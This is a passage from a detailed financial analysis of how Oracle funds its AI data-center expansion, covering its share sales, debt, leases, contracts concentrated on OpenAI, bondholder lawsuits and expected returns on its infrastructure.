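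The fall on June 11 meant the program would dilute existing shareholders more. At the June 10 closing price of $201.26, Oracle would have had to sell about 99 million shares to raise $20 billion. At the next day's close of about $184, it would have had to sell about 109 million, or 3.8% of its existing shares.

### Mandatory convertible preferred stock

Preferred stock ranks between bonds and ordinary shares. Its owners receive a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything, and they are also paid first if the company is wound up. "Mandatory convertible" means that the preferred shares must turn into ordinary shares on a set date, whatever the share price is then, so Oracle never has to repay the $5 billion in cash.

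Oracle issued 50,000 preferred shares in February 2026, each with a face value of $100,000, and investors trade them in $50 slices. The 6.5% annual dividend costs Oracle $325 million a year, which it may pay in cash or ordinary shares. On January 15, 2029, each preferred share will convert into between 499.8 and 624.8 ordinary shares, depending on Oracle's average share price over the preceding weeks.

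The two limits correspond to share prices of about $200 and $160. If the average is between those prices, the owner receives ordinary shares worth $100,000, which is about 556 shares at $180. Below $160, the owner gets the maximum of 624.8 shares, worth about $75,000 at a price of $120. Above $200, the owner gets the minimum of 499.8 shares, worth about $150,000 at a price of $300. Investors take the full risk of a low price and give up the gain between $160 and $200. In return they collect 6.5% a year until 2029, compared with about 1% from Oracle's ordinary dividend at the June share price.

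The yearly dividend is higher than the 4.55% coupon on the three-year bonds Oracle sold the same week. In exchange, Oracle gets equity, but it will issue 25 million to 31 million new shares in 2029, roughly 1% of the company.

### Chips that customers pay for

Oracle needs to raise less money when customers pray or supply their own hardware. In the quarter to May 2026 it signed $67 billion of AI infrastructure contracts, most of which were prepaid or had customers supplying the hardware. Oracle put the total for such arrangements at $75 billion, more than its planned net spending on equipment for the whole year. In its announcement, Oracle described that figure as the value of the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware "portions" of its large AI contracts, but on the call Magouyrk gave it as the total value of the contracts themselves. If he was right, the hardware is worth less than $75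 billion and Oracle saves less, because a contract also covers buildings, power, networks and staff.

Either way, the saving is spread over several years. Oracle did not say how the $75 billion splits between the two kinds of contract, and by the end of May it had received only $4.6 billion in prepayments. Magouyrk said he could not predict how many future customers would bring their own chips, prepay, or leave Oracle to find the capital.

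Oracle's reported debt does not include customer prepayments, although accounting rules treat them partly as loans. Oracle records them as deferred revenue, a liability it settles by supplying computing instead of paying cash. When customers bring their own hardware, Oracle takes on no such liability. In both cases it still has to provide the data center, usually by signing a long lease.

### An illustration for fiscal 2027

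The following calculation combines these sources. It is an illustration, not Oracle's forecast. It assumes that Oracle raises the full $40 billion and that its ordinary business brings in as much cash as in fiscal 2026. It excludes prepayments from operating cash flow to avoid counting them twice.

| Fiscal 2027, illustration | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net cash outlay for capital expenditures | $70bn |
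| Dividends | $6bn |
| Debt falling due | $7bn |
| **Total uses** | **$83bn** |
| New debt and shares | $40bn |
| Operating cash flow at the fiscal 2026 level, without prepayments | $27bn |
| **Total sources** | **$67bn** |
| **Left to find** | **$16bn** |

Oracle could cover the last $16 billion from the $31.3 billion of cash it had at the end of May. That was nearly three times as much as a year earlier, because Oracle had raised more in fiscal 2026 than it spent. If its business didn't grow, it would finish fiscal 2027 with about $15 billion in cash.

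Some growth is likely, since Oracle forecast a 34% increase in revenue. Operating cash flow without prepayments grew by 32% in fiscal 2026. If it grew by 32% again, it would reach about $36 billion, and Oracle would need only $7 billion from its savings. To avoid using its savings at all, Oracle would have to increase that cash flow by almost 60%.

The result depends much more on how much money Oracle raises. If Oracle sold no shares and raised only the other $20 billion, the gap would be $36 billion, more than all its cash. It would then have to borrow more, build more slowly or rely on rapid growth.

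Oracle's finances looked tighter in the first seven months of fiscal 2027 than over the full year. If Oracle spread its equipment spending evenly and issued no debt before January 2027, it would spend about $41 billion on equipment from June to December, $3 billion on dividends and $3 billion to repay a bond due in July. Operating cash flow at the fiscal 2026 rate would cover $16 billion of this. The remaining $31 billion is almost exactly the cash Oracle had at the start of June. To keep a reasonable reserve without new debt, it would have to start selling shares well before January, unless cash came in faster or it spent later.

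Morningstar reached a similar view with a shorter calculation. It subtracted up to $25 billion of customer prepayments and $40 billion of new finance from planned capex. It expected the remaining $30 billion to use up most of Oracle's operating cash flow and push the balance sheet "to its limit". Dividends and maturing debt raise the $30 billion to $43 billion, more than Oracle's operating cash flow in fiscal 2026 even with prepayments included. In Morningstar's model, Oracle obtains more than $250 billion through debt, shares and leases between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2031. Morningstar also hoped management would disclose more about how it would finance the program.

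Oracle said in its Form 10-K that its cash, operating cash flow and available financing would be enough for at least the next twelve months. That statement covers only the part of its planned capital spending that Oracle had already committed to.

### The debt in May 2026

Oracle owed $129.5 billion in bonds, loans and commercial paper on May 31, 2026, up from $92.6 billion a year earlier. Interest expense for the year rose 29% to $4.6 billion. In the last quarter it was $1.4 billion, an annual rate of about $5.8 billion.

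Lenders often compare a company's debt with its EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (the gradual write-down of intangible assets). The ratio shows roughly how many years of earnings the debt represents. For Oracle, EBITDA is calculated as operating income under standard accounting rules plus depreciation and amortization.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
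| Operating income | $17.7bn | $20.6bn |
| Plus depreciation | $3.9bn | $7.6bn |
| Plus amortization | $2.3bn | $1.7bn |
| EBITDA | $23.9bn | $29.9bn |
| Debt at year-end | $92.6bn | $129.5bn |
| Debt divided by EBITDA | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Debt minus cash and securities | $81.4bn | $97.6bn |
| The same, divided by EBITDA | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Oracle's debt grew faster than its earnings, so the usual ratio of debt to earnings rose. The ratio fell slightly when cash and securities were subtracted from debt, because Oracle still held $20.7 billion more of them than a year earlier. Oracle had raised that money to spend it, so the improvement was temporary.

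The ratio also depends on which costs are deducted from earnings. Debt was 3.5 times earnings in May 2026 if employee share awards and restructuring costs are not deducted, as in Oracle's adjusted figures. Share awards cost no cash, but they dilute shareholders, and Oracle has paid restructuring costs in each of the last three years.

EBITDA is also a generous measure for a company that buys so many chips, because it excludes depreciation, which nearly doubled in fiscal 2026. Servers wear out, and Oracle will have to replace them to stay in business. On the other hand, about $40 billion of Oracle's property at the end of May was equipment and construction not yet in use. The ratio already included the debt that funded it, but not the earnings expected from it. Morningstar expected debt to fall below twice adjusted EBITDA by fiscal 2030 despite the heavy spending, but that depends on customers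 paying to use the new equipment.

Oracle does not have to repay most of the debt soon. About $40 billion is due in the five years to May 2031, and the largest yearly amount is $10.1 billion in fiscal 2028. The other $90 billion is due later, some as late as 2066. However, the old debt has low interest rates. The two bonds that mature in fiscal 2027, which total $5.25 billion, have coupons of 2.65% and 2.80%. Replacing them at the 4.95% that Oracle paid on five-year bonds in February would add about $117 million a year to its interest bill without raising any new money.

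### Leases and the developers' loans

A lease commits Oracle to fixed payments, much as a loan does. When a lease begins, Oracle records the present value of the future rent as a liability. This is less than the total rent because money due later is worth less than money due today. Lease liabilities rose from $16.4 billion to $37.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Including them in debt raises the ratio of debt to earnings from 4.3 to 5.1, after adding the year's $2.8 billion operating lease cost back to earnings so that both figures treat leases as debt.

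By the end of May, Oracle had signed another $260 billion of leases, nearly all for data centers. These leases had not started, so they were not yet on its balance sheet. Oracle expected them to begin between the summer of 2026 and fiscal 2029 and to run for 15 to 19 years.

The $260 billion is spread over many years, so it can't be added directly to the $129.5 billion of debt. If the payments were equal and lasted 17 years, Oracle would owe about $15 billion a year once every lease had begun, more than five times its operating lease cost in fiscal 2026. Discounted at 5.7%, the average rate Oracle uses for its existing leases, the payments would be worth roughly $164 billion at the start. This rough estimate suggests that the leases Oracle had yet to begin were a bigger commitment than all its bonds and loans.

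Much of this rent will go toward repaying the debt of the developers that build the data centers. A developer typically sets up a separate company for each site and borrows most of the construction cost. Lenders agree because a large tenant has signed a long lease, and they can expect the rent to cover interest and repayments. In a hypothetical case, a developer might put $2 billion of its own money into a $10 billion site for Oracle and borrow the other $8 billion. That $8 billion is the developer's debt and does not appear among Oracle's borrowings. But repayment depends on Oracle paying its rent, so the lenders are relying on Oracle's credit almost as much as its bondholders are.

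In at least one case, Oracle also guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of a landlord's borrowing on a site whose lease had not started. If the landlord failed to repay the loan when it fell due in September 2026, Oracle could have had to pay instead.

At the end of May, Oracle also owed $13.3 billion under long-term purchase agreements, mainly for data center power. It later committed to buying $19 billion of cloud infrastructure assets over five years, beginning in fiscal 2027.

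### The credit rating and the price of the debt

In June 2026, the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings rated Oracle BBB, two steps above junk. On the June call, Maxson repeated Oracle's commitment to an investment-grade rating, which Oracle could keep after one more downgrade but not two. In July, S&P cut the rating to BBB-, one step above junk, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026).

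Rating agencies also publish an outlook, which indicates where a rating may go next. Bolsamania wrote that S&P kept the outlook "stable" when it cut the rating, which suggests the outlook was also stable in June. This is weak evidence, because agencies often change an outlook to negative before a downgrade and back to stable afterward.

A lower credit rating would add little to the cost of Oracle's existing bank loan. The loan's interest margin rises as the rating falls, but even the highest margin would cost Oracle only about $14 million a year more than it was paying in May. The rating matters more for new bonds, and for the leases Oracle still has to sign, because developers' lenders look at the same rating.

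At the end of May 2026, Oracle's bonds and long-term loans had a face value of $128.1 billion and an estimated market value of $114.4 billion, or 89 cents on the dollar, compared with 90 cents a year earlier. Much of the discount comes from old bonds with low interest rates. For example, few investors would pay full price for a bond due in 2050 that pays 3.60% when Oracle's new 30-year bonds pay 6.70%.

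But the total discount grew from $9.0 billion to $13.7 billion in a year when Oracle sold $43 billion of new bonds at close to face value. Its bonds must therefore have lost value on average after investors bought them. Higher interest rates across the market and doubts about Oracle could each explain some of this loss. By mid-July, after the downgrade, investors were pricing the debt closer to junk than its rating implied, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026).

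## Will the signed contracts bring in the money?

Oracle intends to repay its lenders and landlords with fees from contracts it has already signed. On May 31, 2026, its remaining performance obligations (RPO), the contracted revenue it had not yet recognized, were $638 billion, nearly five times what it owed in bonds, loans and commercial paper. But Oracle does not expect to earn most of that money until at least three years after that date, and a single customer, OpenAI, may account for almost half of the total.

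### When Oracle expects the revenue

On the June call, Maxson said Oracle expected to record 12% of its RPO as revenue within twelve months and another 34% in the two years after that. Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, a summary of the Form 10-K, gives another 34% for the period after those three years. *Complaint for Violations of the Securities Act of 1933* (2026), an early version of a lawsuit by Oracle bondholders, shows that this period ran from month 37 to month 60 in an earlier Oracle filing. The table assumes Oracle used the same periods in both years.

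| Expected as revenue | RPO in August 2025 | | RPO in May 2026 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 10% | $46bn | 12% | $77bn |
| Months 13 to 36 | 25% | $114bn | 34% | $217bn |
| Months 37 to 60 | 34% | $155bn | 34% | $217bn |
| Later | 31% | $141bn | 20% | $128bn |
| Total (rounded) | | $455bn | | $638bn |

About $345 billion, or 54% of the total, was due after May 2029. But the share of RPO that Oracle expected to earn within three years had risen from 35% in August 2025 to 46% in May 2026. That 46% consisted of 12% in the first year and 34% in the next two, and Maxson expected both shares to increase over the coming quarters. By the autumn, the first-year share had risen to 13% of a slightly larger RPO, according to *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026).

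The contracts make Oracle's revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 fairly secure, provided it opens its data centers on time. RPO covers the whole company, including software support, and $77 billion of it is due within a year. That is about 85% of the $90 billion Oracle forecast, so new sales and renewals have to supply only the other $13 billion.

Contracts cover a smaller share of the revenue Oracle hopes for after that. Maxson reaffirmed a target of 31% average annual growth through fiscal 2030, which works out to about $221 billion of revenue in that year. If revenue rose at a steady rate from $90 billion to that level, Oracle would take in about $286 billion across fiscal 2028 and 2029. It has $217 billion under contract for those two years, about three-quarters of that total.

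A big rise in RPO can have little effect on revenue at first. In the quarter to November 2025, RPO grew by about $68 billion. Kehring said computing capacity for most of the new business would be available soon, but he raised the revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 by only $4 billion.

How much of its RPO Oracle collects also depends on whether its customers can pay. US accounting rules allow a company to count a contract only if it judges at the start that the customer will probably pay, but some of these contracts run into the 2030s. A contract could also bring in more than the amount Oracle reports, because Oracle leaves some variable fees out of RPO.

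### From $138 billion to $638 billion in a year

| End of quarter | RPO | Increase in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $138bn | |
| August 2025 | $455bn | $317bn |
| November 2025 | $523bn | $68bn |
| February 2026 | $553bn | $29bn |
| May 2026 | $638bn | $85bn |

Nearly two-thirds of the year's increase came between June and August 2025, when Oracle signed its four contracts with three unnamed customers. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that Oracle's annual report attributed the whole year's increase of $500 billion to "certain significant cloud contracts". If one of the contracts was worth $300 billion, as widely reported, it would explain almost all of that summer's growth.

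### The OpenAI contract

The reported contract commits OpenAI to buy $300 billion of computing over five years, starting in 2027. The bondholders' complaint puts the capacity at about 4.5 gigawatts, nearly four times what Oracle delivered to all its customers in fiscal 2026. OpenAI would pay an average of $60 billion a year, close to Oracle's entire revenue of $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026.

The $300 billion value of Oracle's contract with OpenAI came from news reports. Cape Fear Advisors searched Oracle's filings and both companies' own statements and found neither that figure nor any breakdown of remaining performance obligations (RPO) by customer. The two companies had jointly announced data center projects under Stargate, but the complaint's claim that they announced the $300 billion contract on September 10, 2025 is doubtful.

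The nearest official figure is in a June 30, 2025 filing, where Oracle said it had signed a cloud contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. Oracle did not name the customer. Fiscal 2028 begins in June 2027, which fits the reported start of the OpenAI contract, but $30 billion is only half that contract's average annual fee. The filing may describe the same contract if the fees start low and rise, or if OpenAI later agreed to buy more. In a November 20, 2026 statement, Oracle referred to "our contract with OpenAI" without giving its value.

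If the $300 billion figure is right, OpenAI accounted for about 66% of Oracle's RPO in August 2025 and 47% in May 2026. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), which argues that Oracle's credit rating is too high, put OpenAI's share at about 45% of the $664 billion that Oracle reported in September. That comes to $299 billion, so Dubitsky probably divided the same reported figure by the new total, in which case the estimate is not independent evidence.

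OpenAI's actual share of RPO could be higher. A Michigan pension fund that sued Oracle in July 2026 says OpenAI accounted for almost all of the growth in RPO from about $97 billion to $523 billion in the year to November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Investors sue Oracle, say it hid how shaky the OpenAI deal was* (2026). If so, OpenAI's contracts would have to be worth well over $300 billion.

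Oracle could publish how much of its remaining performance obligations (RPO) comes from each large customer, but the rules do not require it to. They require a US company to disclose any customer that supplied 10% or more of its past revenue, and Oracle had no such customer in fiscal 2024, 2025 or 2026. Oracle did warn in its Form 10-K that some of its cloud infrastructure services were "more concentrated among a number of large customers".

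Under the 10% disclosure test, OpenAI must have accounted for less than $6.7 billion of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, so its payments would have to grow to at least about nine times that year's level to reach $60 billion a year. If OpenAI supplies more than about $9 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027, Oracle will have to disclose a customer of that size in its next annual report, due in mid-2027.

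Oracle also depends on OpenAI in the years when it most needs revenue to grow. If OpenAI paid evenly from June 2027, it would supply $120 billion of the $217 billion that Oracle expected from its contracts in fiscal 2028 and 2029. OpenAI will probably pay less than that in those years, because some of the largest sites do not open until the second half of 2027 and will take time to fill. It would then owe more in the early 2030s.

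### Can OpenAI afford it?

OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. It had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. OpenAI's average annual payment to Oracle would exceed that revenue by about $10 billion.

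Mark wrote that investors had earlier used a figure of $70 billion. Axios reported in October 2026 that this figure was higher because it counted sales through partners in full. Even on that basis, OpenAI would have only $10 billion a year left for staff, other suppliers and everything else.

OpenAI is also losing money. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it received. Its revenue was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

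OpenAI could still afford the contract if its revenue keeps growing rapidly. Its revenue in that quarter was almost triple that of a year earlier. If its annualized revenue tripled again, to $150 billion, an average year's payment to Oracle would take 40% of it. If revenue only doubled, to $100 billion, the payment would take 60%. The first payments should also be below average, and some of them may replace what OpenAI now pays other companies for computing.

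Until revenue grows that much, OpenAI will have to pay partly with money from investors. Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*, also said that OpenAI's ability to pay depends on raising money. Oracle's largest contract is therefore at risk if OpenAI's sales are weak or if investors lose confidence. A loss of confidence would probably also make it harder for Oracle to borrow.

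The Michigan fund alleges that OpenAI's finance chief privately questioned whether the company could afford all its cloud contracts, and that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. The fund's lawsuit is about bonds sold in February 2026, so even if the allegations are true, they describe OpenAI's position before most of that year's growth.

If OpenAI paid late or asked to buy less, Oracle would still owe rent on the data centers and would probably have already paid for the chips. Most of Oracle's large contracts with prepaid or customer-supplied chips date from December 2025 or later, well after news of the OpenAI contract, so OpenAI is unlikely to have paid for most of its chips in advance. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI can cancel or what it would owe if it did.

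### Oracle's other customers

Oracle replies that it has other large customers and could rent the chips to somebody else. On the June call, Magouyrk said that four customers had each signed for more than $8 billion in the latest quarter. That adds up to at least $32 billion, about half of the quarter's $67 billion of AI infrastructure contracts. He expected AI to produce many successful companies and wanted Oracle to serve all of them.

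He did not name the four, and OpenAI could be one of them. But if OpenAI's share stayed at $300 billion, the rest of Oracle's RPO grew from about $155 billion in August 2025 to $338 billion in May 2026. That would be a real improvement, because the other customers' contracts would be worth more than OpenAI's. The improvement would be smaller if OpenAI had signed for more in the meantime.

Magouyrk also gave figures on contract renewals. Contracts for 30,500 GPUs, held by 59 customers, came up for renewal between March and May 2026. About half of the customers renewed, and they kept 92% of the GPUs. The others gave up roughly 2,400, most of which Oracle rented to new customers within the same quarter. Customers were using 97.5% of Oracle's GPUs worldwide.

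In the next quarter, GPU use rose to 97.9%, and Oracle renewed or resold capacity at prices 20% above those in the old contracts, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. Older chips usually lose value as faster ones arrive, so the increase is good evidence that computing power was scarce in 2026.

It is much weaker evidence that Oracle could replace OpenAI. AlphaSense also reported that Oracle had recently delivered 850 megawatts of capacity containing more than 300,000 GPUs. At that ratio, 4.5 gigawatts would hold about 1.6 million GPUs, more than 600 times the number that customers gave up in the spring. Future chips may use more power each, which would lower the total, but it would still be far larger. If OpenAI could no longer pay, other AI companies might well be cutting back too, and Oracle would have to find new customers in a falling market.

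Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, asked on the June call how new competitors would affect Oracle's renewals and profit margins. Magouyrk replied that demand was "still massively higher than supply" several years into the AI boom. He expected more companies to enter the market, but thought renewals would depend mainly on how well Oracle served its customers in the meantime. He may be right about 2026, but the OpenAI contract would run until about 2032, and Oracle's data center leases last well beyond that.

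In November 2026, Oracle said that it had all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract, that the Abilene site was nearly complete, and that it was on track to receive the first chips for Shackelford County within weeks. This makes Oracle more likely to deliver the computing on time, but it does not make OpenAI any more able to pay for it.

### The bondholders' lawsuits

Some investors who bought Oracle's bonds say it should have told them more about these risks. In January 2026, bondholders led by the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued Oracle in a New York state court over the $18 billion of bonds it had sold the previous September, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. They also sued Ellison, Catz, the chief accounting officer Maria Smith and 16 banks that helped sell the bonds. They want to represent everyone who bought the bonds and are seeking unspecified damages.

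The bondholders' first claim is that Oracle was already planning to take on more debt when it told buyers that it "may" do so. About seven weeks after the bond sale, news emerged of $38 billion in loans for two data centers, in Texas and Wisconsin, that would serve OpenAI. The bondholders say the bonds then fell in value and began trading at yields similar to those of lower-rated companies.

The sites' developer, Vantage Data Centers, or a company it had set up for the purpose, probably borrowed the $38 billion, though the complaint treats it as Oracle's own debt. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the annual report, Oracle received $46.1 billion from bonds, term loans and other borrowings in fiscal 2026. Bonds made up $43 billion of this, leaving about $3 billion for all other borrowing, far less than the $38 billion.

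Oracle can therefore argue that it did not take out these loans. The bondholders can answer that Oracle's rent would repay the loans, and that Oracle itself sold another $25 billion of bonds in February 2026. They would still have to show that Oracle was planning to borrow more when it sold the first bonds in September.

The bondholders also claim that Oracle concealed its "heavy dependence" on building data centers for OpenAI. The early complaint focused on borrowing, but the case included this claim by the time the court ruled. According to Ehsan, the bondholders say about $300 billion of the $455.3 billion of RPO in August 2025 came from OpenAI.

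On December 2, 2026, Justice Andrew Borrok refused Oracle's request to dismiss the case. According to Ehsan, who cited another account of the decision, the judge said Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" by attributing the jump in RPO only to certain significant cloud contracts. The judge found it reasonable to allege that Oracle had misled investors about its overall creditworthiness and the value of the bonds, according to CFi.CN's *甲骨文误导债持人隐瞒OpenAI依赖 法官拒驳回* (2026).

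The bondholders are suing under the Securities Act of 1933, which makes it easier to win than in an ordinary fraud case. They generally have to show that the documents for the bond sale misstated or left out something that would have mattered to a reasonable investor, but they do not have to prove that Oracle meant to mislead anyone. They did not have to prove anything at this stage, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim.

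The ruling therefore does not establish that OpenAI accounted for $300 billion of RPO, that Oracle had already planned more borrowing, or that either omission would have mattered to buyers. The complaint may have made the last point harder for the bondholders to prove. If the companies announced the OpenAI contract on September 10, as the bondholders allege, buyers could have known about it two weeks before the bond sale. Oracle might argue that buyers had learned enough from news reports, and the bondholders might reply that such reports are no substitute for confirmation from Oracle.

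The Michigan fund, the City of Sterling Heights Police & Fire Retirement System, filed its separate case in a Tennessee state court over the $25 billion of bonds sold in February. The fund says Oracle knew that OpenAI had missed targets and might have difficulty paying, but did not tell investors. That claim may be harder to prove, because the fund would have to show what was happening inside OpenAI and how much Oracle knew about it. Oracle declined to comment when the fund sued.

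The New York case can now move toward discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Ehsan considered this the biggest risk for Oracle's shareholders because it could make details of the OpenAI contract public. Those details might include how much of Oracle's RPO depends on OpenAI and what happens if OpenAI cannot pay.

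## What return does Oracle expect on its data centers?

Even if every customer pays in full, a data center is worth building only if the fees exceed the cost of the equipment, the site and the borrowing. On the June call, a Deutsche Bank analyst asked Maxson how investors should judge Oracle's returns while it was spending so heavily. She said large infrastructure projects would earn a percentage return on invested capital in the "high 20s" once they reached full revenue.

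Maxson's formula adds depreciation back to profit, which gives about $28 a year on every $100 invested. Without that addition, the yearly profit would be closer to $11.

### The formula and a $100 example

Return on invested capital normally means a year's operating profit after tax, with depreciation already deducted, divided by the money invested in the business. Maxson used a version that she called a back-of-the-envelope calculation, which Dolphin Research transcribed more clearly than Moomoo:

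(after-tax operating profit + depreciation) ÷ total investment in the project

Because depreciation is not a cash payment, adding it back gives roughly the cash that a project produces each year. At 28%, Oracle would recover its investment in a little over three and a half years. But the equipment wears out, so part of that cash only replaces what Oracle spent at the start.

How much of the $28 is profit depends on how long the equipment lasts. *Property, Plant and Equipment*, a note to Oracle's annual accounts, gives an estimated life of six years for servers and networking equipment. The table uses six years as the main case and also shows two shorter lives.

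| For every $100 invested | Six years | Five years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return on Oracle's formula | $28.0 | $28.0 | $28.0 |
| Minus yearly depreciation | $16.7 | $20.0 | $25.0 |
| Yearly profit after tax | $11.3 | $8.0 | $3.0 |
| Total cash over the equipment's life | $168 | $140 | $112 |
| Equivalent yearly interest rate | 17% | 12% | 5% |

The last row shows the interest rate a savings account would need to match the project. At 17%, a $100 deposit would let you withdraw $28 at the end of each year for six years, leaving the account empty. This is the fairest single figure for the example. The 11% slightly understates the return because it compares each year's profit with the full $100, although Oracle has recovered some of that money by then. With a four-year life, the rate would be 5%, roughly what Oracle's February 2026 bonds cost it after the tax deduction for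 interest.

Oracle's formula can't show this difference. A project that only earned back its cost over six years would still have a calculated return of about 17%. If the equipment wore out sooner, the calculated return would rise slightly, because larger depreciation deductions reduce tax. The table ignores this effect.

### Where a figure in the high 20s could come from

Maxson did not show the numbers behind her estimate, but Oracle had given investors an example in October 2025. In the example, a customer orders about one gigawatt of GPUs and pays $10 billion a year for six years. The direct costs of providing the service come to $39 billion of the $60 billion, which leaves Oracle 35% of the revenue as its gross margin. Oracle's *Financial Analyst Meeting 2025* (2025) set a gross margin target of 30% to 40% for AI infrastructure.

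Land, the data center and power make up about 35% of the costs, and computing, networking and storage equipment makes up the rest, according to CRN's *How Oracle Is Differentiating For The Agentic AI Era*. The equipment therefore costs about $25 billion. If Oracle buys only this equipment, leases the site and pays 20% tax (close to its adjusted rate in fiscal 2026), its yearly profit is $3.5 billion before tax and $2.8 billion after. Adding back $4.2 billion of depreciation gives $7.0 billion, or 28% of the investment. Maxson probably had a contract like this in mind.

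The same calculation works for other margins.

| Gross margin on the contract | Return on Oracle's formula | After-tax profit as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 7% |
| 30% | 25% | 9% |
| 35% | 28% | 11% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

From the top row to the bottom, profit doubles as a share of investment, but the return on Oracle's formula rises only from 24% to 30%. A return in the mid-20s instead of 30% would therefore mean much less profit than the small difference suggests.

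The 25% row uses the margin that an analyst at the bank Mizuho had expected for Oracle's cloud infrastructure shortly before the October meeting (Sun, 2025). A press report that month had also questioned how profitable AI computing was. TipRanks' *Oracle rises after discussing AI infrastructure margins* reported that Oracle's shares were up about 5% on the afternoon the company presented the 35% example. They fell as much as 8.2% the next day as attention turned to how quickly Oracle could build, according to Fortune's *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand* (2025).

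### Morningstar's estimate of revenue per dollar

Morningstar expected Oracle's $90 billion to $95 billion of capital spending in fiscal 2027 to bring in more than $30 billion of revenue a year once the new capacity was fully in use, or about 33 cents a year per dollar spent. In Oracle's October example, $25 billion of equipment brings in $10 billion a year, or about 40 cents per dollar.

Both sources put revenue at about $10 billion a year per gigawatt, but they differ on cost. Morningstar's figures imply capex of a little over $30 billion per gigawatt. If Oracle's example used that figure and nothing else changed, the gross margin would fall to about 26% and the return on Oracle's formula to about 23%. After-tax profit would be about 7% of the investment, the same as in the Mizuho case.

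This comparison probably makes Oracle's contracts look worse than they are. One year's capex is only a rough guide to the cost of that year's new capacity, and some of it pays for fitting out buildings, which last longer than servers. Some contracts also let the price rise with Oracle's costs. Still, the comparison shows how much the return depends on equipment prices, which had risen since October 2025, at least for memory and storage.

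### What the example leaves out

Neither Oracle's formula nor the usual one deducts interest. Investors are supposed to compare the return with the cost of the money separately. If Oracle borrowed the full $100 at 5.70%, the coupon on the ten-year bonds it issued in February, interest would cost about $4.60 after tax in the first year. That would cut the year's profit from $11.30 to about $6.80 with a six-year life, and from $8 to $3.40 with a five-year life. The interest would shrink as Oracle repaid the loan.

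Maxson's figure also applies only after a project reaches full revenue. If the equipment in the $100 example sat idle for six months and then worked for six years, the equivalent interest rate would fall from 17% to just under 15%. But at the October meeting, an executive said the 35% margin covered more than the years after a site was running, so it may already include some start-up costs.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of Oracle's sales staff, research and head office. It counts rent as a yearly cost but does not include the lease in the investment, even though Oracle expected its future data center leases to run for 15 to 19 years. A six-year customer contract would cover less than half of such a lease. When it ended, Oracle would need another customer for the building, and probably new chips.

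On the other hand, the example assumes the equipment is worth nothing after six years. Maxson said her estimate did not rely on any value after that point either, and suggested that GPUs might not need replacing as soon as expected. If the chips in the $100 example earned half as much in a seventh year, they would bring in another $14.

Oracle expects a higher return when customers bring their own hardware, because it invests less. Maxson and Magouyrk both said margins on these contracts were as good as on others. But Oracle's profit in dollars can still be smaller. If the customer in the October example supplied all $25 billion of equipment, Oracle's costs would be about $14 billion. At a 35% margin, it would make a profit of about $7 billion over six years instead of $21 billion. It would also take much less risk and could put the money it saved to other uses.

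### Why the company's gross margin is falling

Oracle's company-wide gross margin fell from 70.5% in fiscal 2025 to 65.8% in fiscal 2026, based on the revenue and costs in its June results. Maxson had put the fall at around five points, in line with expectations. She forecast another fall in fiscal 2027 but did not say how large.

Some of the decline in margin would happen even if every contract met its target. Infrastructure for ordinary business customers has a gross margin of 65% to 80%, about twice that of AI infrastructure, according to CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting*. Suppose a company earns a gross margin of 75% on four-fifths of its sales and 35% on the rest, for an average of 67%. If the low-margin business grows to two-fifths of sales, the average falls to 59%, even though the margin on each business is unchanged.

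Maxson's other explanation was that rent and depreciation begin when a site opens, while revenue takes longer to build up. She expected infrastructure margins to "improve rapidly" as projects reached their full contracted revenue. Rebecca Wettemann, an industry analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, also expected better margins once the new data centers were running.

The accounts for fiscal 2026 are consistent with a temporary squeeze but do not prove it. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose by $7.9 billion, and infrastructure expenses across the cloud and software business rose by about $5.7 billion. If all of the added expense was for cloud infrastructure, Oracle kept just over a quarter of the extra revenue, less than its target of 30% to 40%. The true share was probably higher, because some of the added expense must have supported cloud applications. But the revenue also included database services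 and other business that should earn far more than 40%, which suggests that the AI contracts alone earned less than the average.

In October 2026, Oracle (2026) set a target for fiscal 2030 of at least $225 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 40% or more, compared with 43% in fiscal 2026. A year earlier, it had planned for $166 billion of infrastructure revenue in fiscal 2030. If that revenue earned a gross margin of 35%, the rest of the business earned 80%, and overhead stayed at its fiscal 2026 level of about $16 billion, the operating margin would be roughly 40%, or just under the target. With a 30% gross margin on infrastructure, it would be about 36%. Oracle would therefore need infrastructure margins around the middle of its AI range or better, and business customers with higher margins would help.

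### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Critics think Oracle's six-year estimate is too long for AI chips, because much faster chips come out every few years and customers may then pay much less for the old ones. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that large cloud companies, including Oracle, were overstating their profits by using estimates that were too long. Amazon had already shortened the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of development in AI.

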